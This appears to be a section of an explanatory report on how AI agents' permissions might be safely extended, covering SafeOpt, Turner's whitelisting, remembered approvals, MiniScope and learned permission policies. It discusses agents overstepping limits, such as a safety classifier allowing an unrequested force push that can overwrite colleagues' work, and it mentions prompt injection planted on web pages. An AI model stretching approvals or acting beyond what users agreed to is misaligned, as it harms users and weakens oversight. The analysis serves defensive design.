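| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of questions after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

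These are worst-case limits, and a real system could do much better. But describing a build server takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent there would stop asking within a human lifetime.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so an agent that learned to match them would allow most of those commands.

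### Do similar commands have similar effects?

SafeOpt and the method from Plaut and colleagues both need similar actions to have similar effects. This is plausible for numerical settings, such as how many builds to run, how much memory to use or how large a discount to offer, but it is false for the text of commands. On a Linux machine, "rm -rf cache/*" deletes the contents of one folder. With a space added before the slash, it becomes an instruction to delete nearly everything on the computer.

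If changing one character can move an action from harmless to the worst outcome on the scale, then L has to be as large as the whole scale. Approving one command then gives no evidence about similar ones, so the safe set never grows. This brings back the lookup table, where each risky action needs 3,000 harmless runs of its own because runs of similar actions don't count as evidence for it.

Two actions can be too different even when their text is identical. The cleanup script's text stays the same when the other team adds the release folder to its settings file, so the measure of distance has to include the context.

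The obvious repair is to compare actions by their effects, such as which files an action deletes and whether anyone can restore them. Plaut and colleagues require only that local generalization hold under some description of the situation, and the agent doesn't have to know L. But the agent does have to judge whether a new situation is close to an old one, and for a script this means predicting what the script will do. The agent therefore still needs a predictor, and smoothness can only extend a good prediction to new cases.

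Attackers are a further difficulty, because one version of the second theorem assumes that situations arise partly at random, and someone who plants instructions on a web page can choose the exact words. The other version allows for this but puts a much stricter limit on the mentor's rule. Even the rule "act if the number is below some cut-off" breaks that limit when the number can take any value between 0 and 1, although Plaut and colleagues can handle some such rules separately.

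### Listing kinds of change

If the effects of actions matter more than their text, perhaps someone could list the permitted effects. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) proposed this in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) for agents that learn from rewards. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room because nobody told it to avoid vases. Nobody can list everything such a robot might break, so Turner suggested allowing a few kinds of change and penalising all others. He called this whitelisting, an older term for allowlisting.

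The agent divides the world into objects and keeps a probability for what each one is. When its action changes those probabilities, for instance from "vase" to "broken pieces," it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that kind of change is on a list of acceptable changes. The list can come from a few videos of such changes. It records the direction of each change, so it can permit mending a vase but not breaking one.

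Turner tested this in 100 small simulated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent broke none and still finished every level.

Turner thinks an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is the usual argument for default deny, but missing an opportunity can also do damage, as when an agent fails to free a full disk. He suggests that the agent could notice when one unlisted change is blocking many useful plans and ask permission to add it. The list would then grow as needed, though somebody would still have to approve each entry. He adds that the agent should be indifferent to the answer, so that it has no reason to manipulate the person.

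Most of the objections come from Turner himself or from the discussion of *Worrying about the Vase* on the forum LessWrong. He and several commenters took the "clinginess" objection most seriously. The penalty applies to any unlisted change the agent sees, so the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. This matters less for a guard that only allows or blocks the agent's own actions, because the agent gains nothing by preventing other people's.

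Other objections carry over to software:

- **The list depends on how the agent divides up the world.** In Turner's example, the list forbids breaking a floor into tiles, but the agent comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles and starts removing them. Likewise, a rule that permits deleting "old build files" depends on whether last month's release counts as one.
- **Some harm changes no visible object.** Turner notes that his method would not penalise passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. Software agents mostly handle information, so this gap is much larger for them. An agent that emails a password to a stranger leaves every file as it was.
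- **Permitted changes combine.** If the list lets the agent turn A into B and B into C, it also lets the agent turn A into C. An agent that may move any file to a scratch folder, and may delete anything in that folder, may delete any file.
- **Some tasks have many side effects.** One commenter gave the examples of making money and winning a war. Another thought it would be hard to list all the important consequences of a goal such as curing a disease.

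Still, effects seem easier to list than actions. One entry about deletion covers deleting by shell command, Python script or mouse click, as well as by methods nobody has thought of. But this shifts work from the engineer to the predictor. If the engineer permits deleting anything that the next build will recreate, the predictor has to identify those files.

### Remembered approvals

Current products mostly extend permissions more simply, by remembering what the user has approved. The hard part is deciding how broadly each approval should apply.

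Fleming and colleagues propose the narrowest version to save time. Their system would store its automatic approvals and reuse them for identical requests without consulting the model again, so the set of permitted actions doesn't grow. A stored approval can still be wrong if the situation has changed since the first request, as with the edited settings file.

MiniScope, the system that finds the smallest set of permissions for a plan, lets the user allow each new permission the agent needs once, for the session or always. This choice applies to a whole category of operations, as defined by the service. Google's cloud storage, for example, has 81 operations but only five categories. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system needed confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

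The drawback is that an approval also covers actions the user never saw. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an attack that uses another operation in the approved category, or the approved operation with different details. For example, if a user always allows the agent to send email so that it can reply to a colleague, the agent can also email a stranger.

A model reviewer can stretch an approval in a subtler way. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), a set of code changes proposed for a project. This might mean fixing typos, removing leftover test code or combining several small commits into one. Combining commits that are already on a shared server often requires a force push, which can overwrite a colleague's work. Each step from the request to the force push seems reasonable, but the user never agreed to that risk.

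Anthropic gives this request as an example of how Claude Code's classifier goes wrong. The user asked for a cleanup but didn't mention force-pushing, and the classifier allowed it anyway. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that approval to cover the new action too. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

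SafeOpt suggests that an approval should cover more actions when the approved action has a larger safety margin. In the build example, a trial with 30 GB to spare cleared six more settings, while one with 3 GB to spare cleared none. By the same logic, permission to fix one typo can reasonably cover other typos, but permission for one force push should cover only that push. A fixed option such as "always allow" extends both permissions equally. A click is weaker evidence than a SafeOpt trial because it records what someone agreed to, not what the action did.

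### Policies learned from past decisions

A system could go further by learning a user's preferences from past decisions and applying them to new requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built one for personal data. They asked 205 people whether an assistant should share particular items with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. A language model then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier ones, some facts about that person, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

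The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and the system granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. When it decided only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Default deny has the same trade-off, except that it refuses the uncertain requests instead of asking the user about them.

The model's accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past decisions to about 78% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. A system that granted every request would have scored 69%, slightly more than the model with no history, because people granted that share of the requests in the data. But that system would also have granted every request that people wanted to refuse, while the model with no history granted about 31% of them.

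Preferences didn't always transfer from one area to another. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and smart-home devices, but usually not about finance, shopping or social matters. The system predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. People also disagreed most about sensitive items, so other people's choices are least informative where a mistake would do the most harm. Participants split almost evenly on account credentials but largely agreed about music listening history.

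Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, used written preferences instead of past decisions. They collected 307 short privacy statements and 14,682 decisions about smartphone apps, such as whether a game may use the microphone. Without a privacy statement, language models' decisions matched the majority's on up to 86% of the tasks, but the match with some individuals' decisions was as low as 27%. Adding a person's statement made the predictions much better for some people and worse for others.

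However, agreement with users isn't always the right goal. When users and a model disagreed, users preferred the model's choice 49% of the time after seeing it and the reasons for it. Groschupp and colleagues also found that strictly following people's stated preferences can be less safe, because people tend to grant too much.

Both studies used hypothetical requests for data, which are simpler than an agent's scripts. Wu and colleagues also scored their system only on cases where people had chosen to always share or never share, leaving out cases where people hadn't wanted a standing rule.

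Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a model trained on their decisions could match them more than 90% of the time by approving everything. It would learn more from what happened after each approval, as SafeOpt does from its trials, though the harm from a deletion may not be noticed until someone looks for the file.
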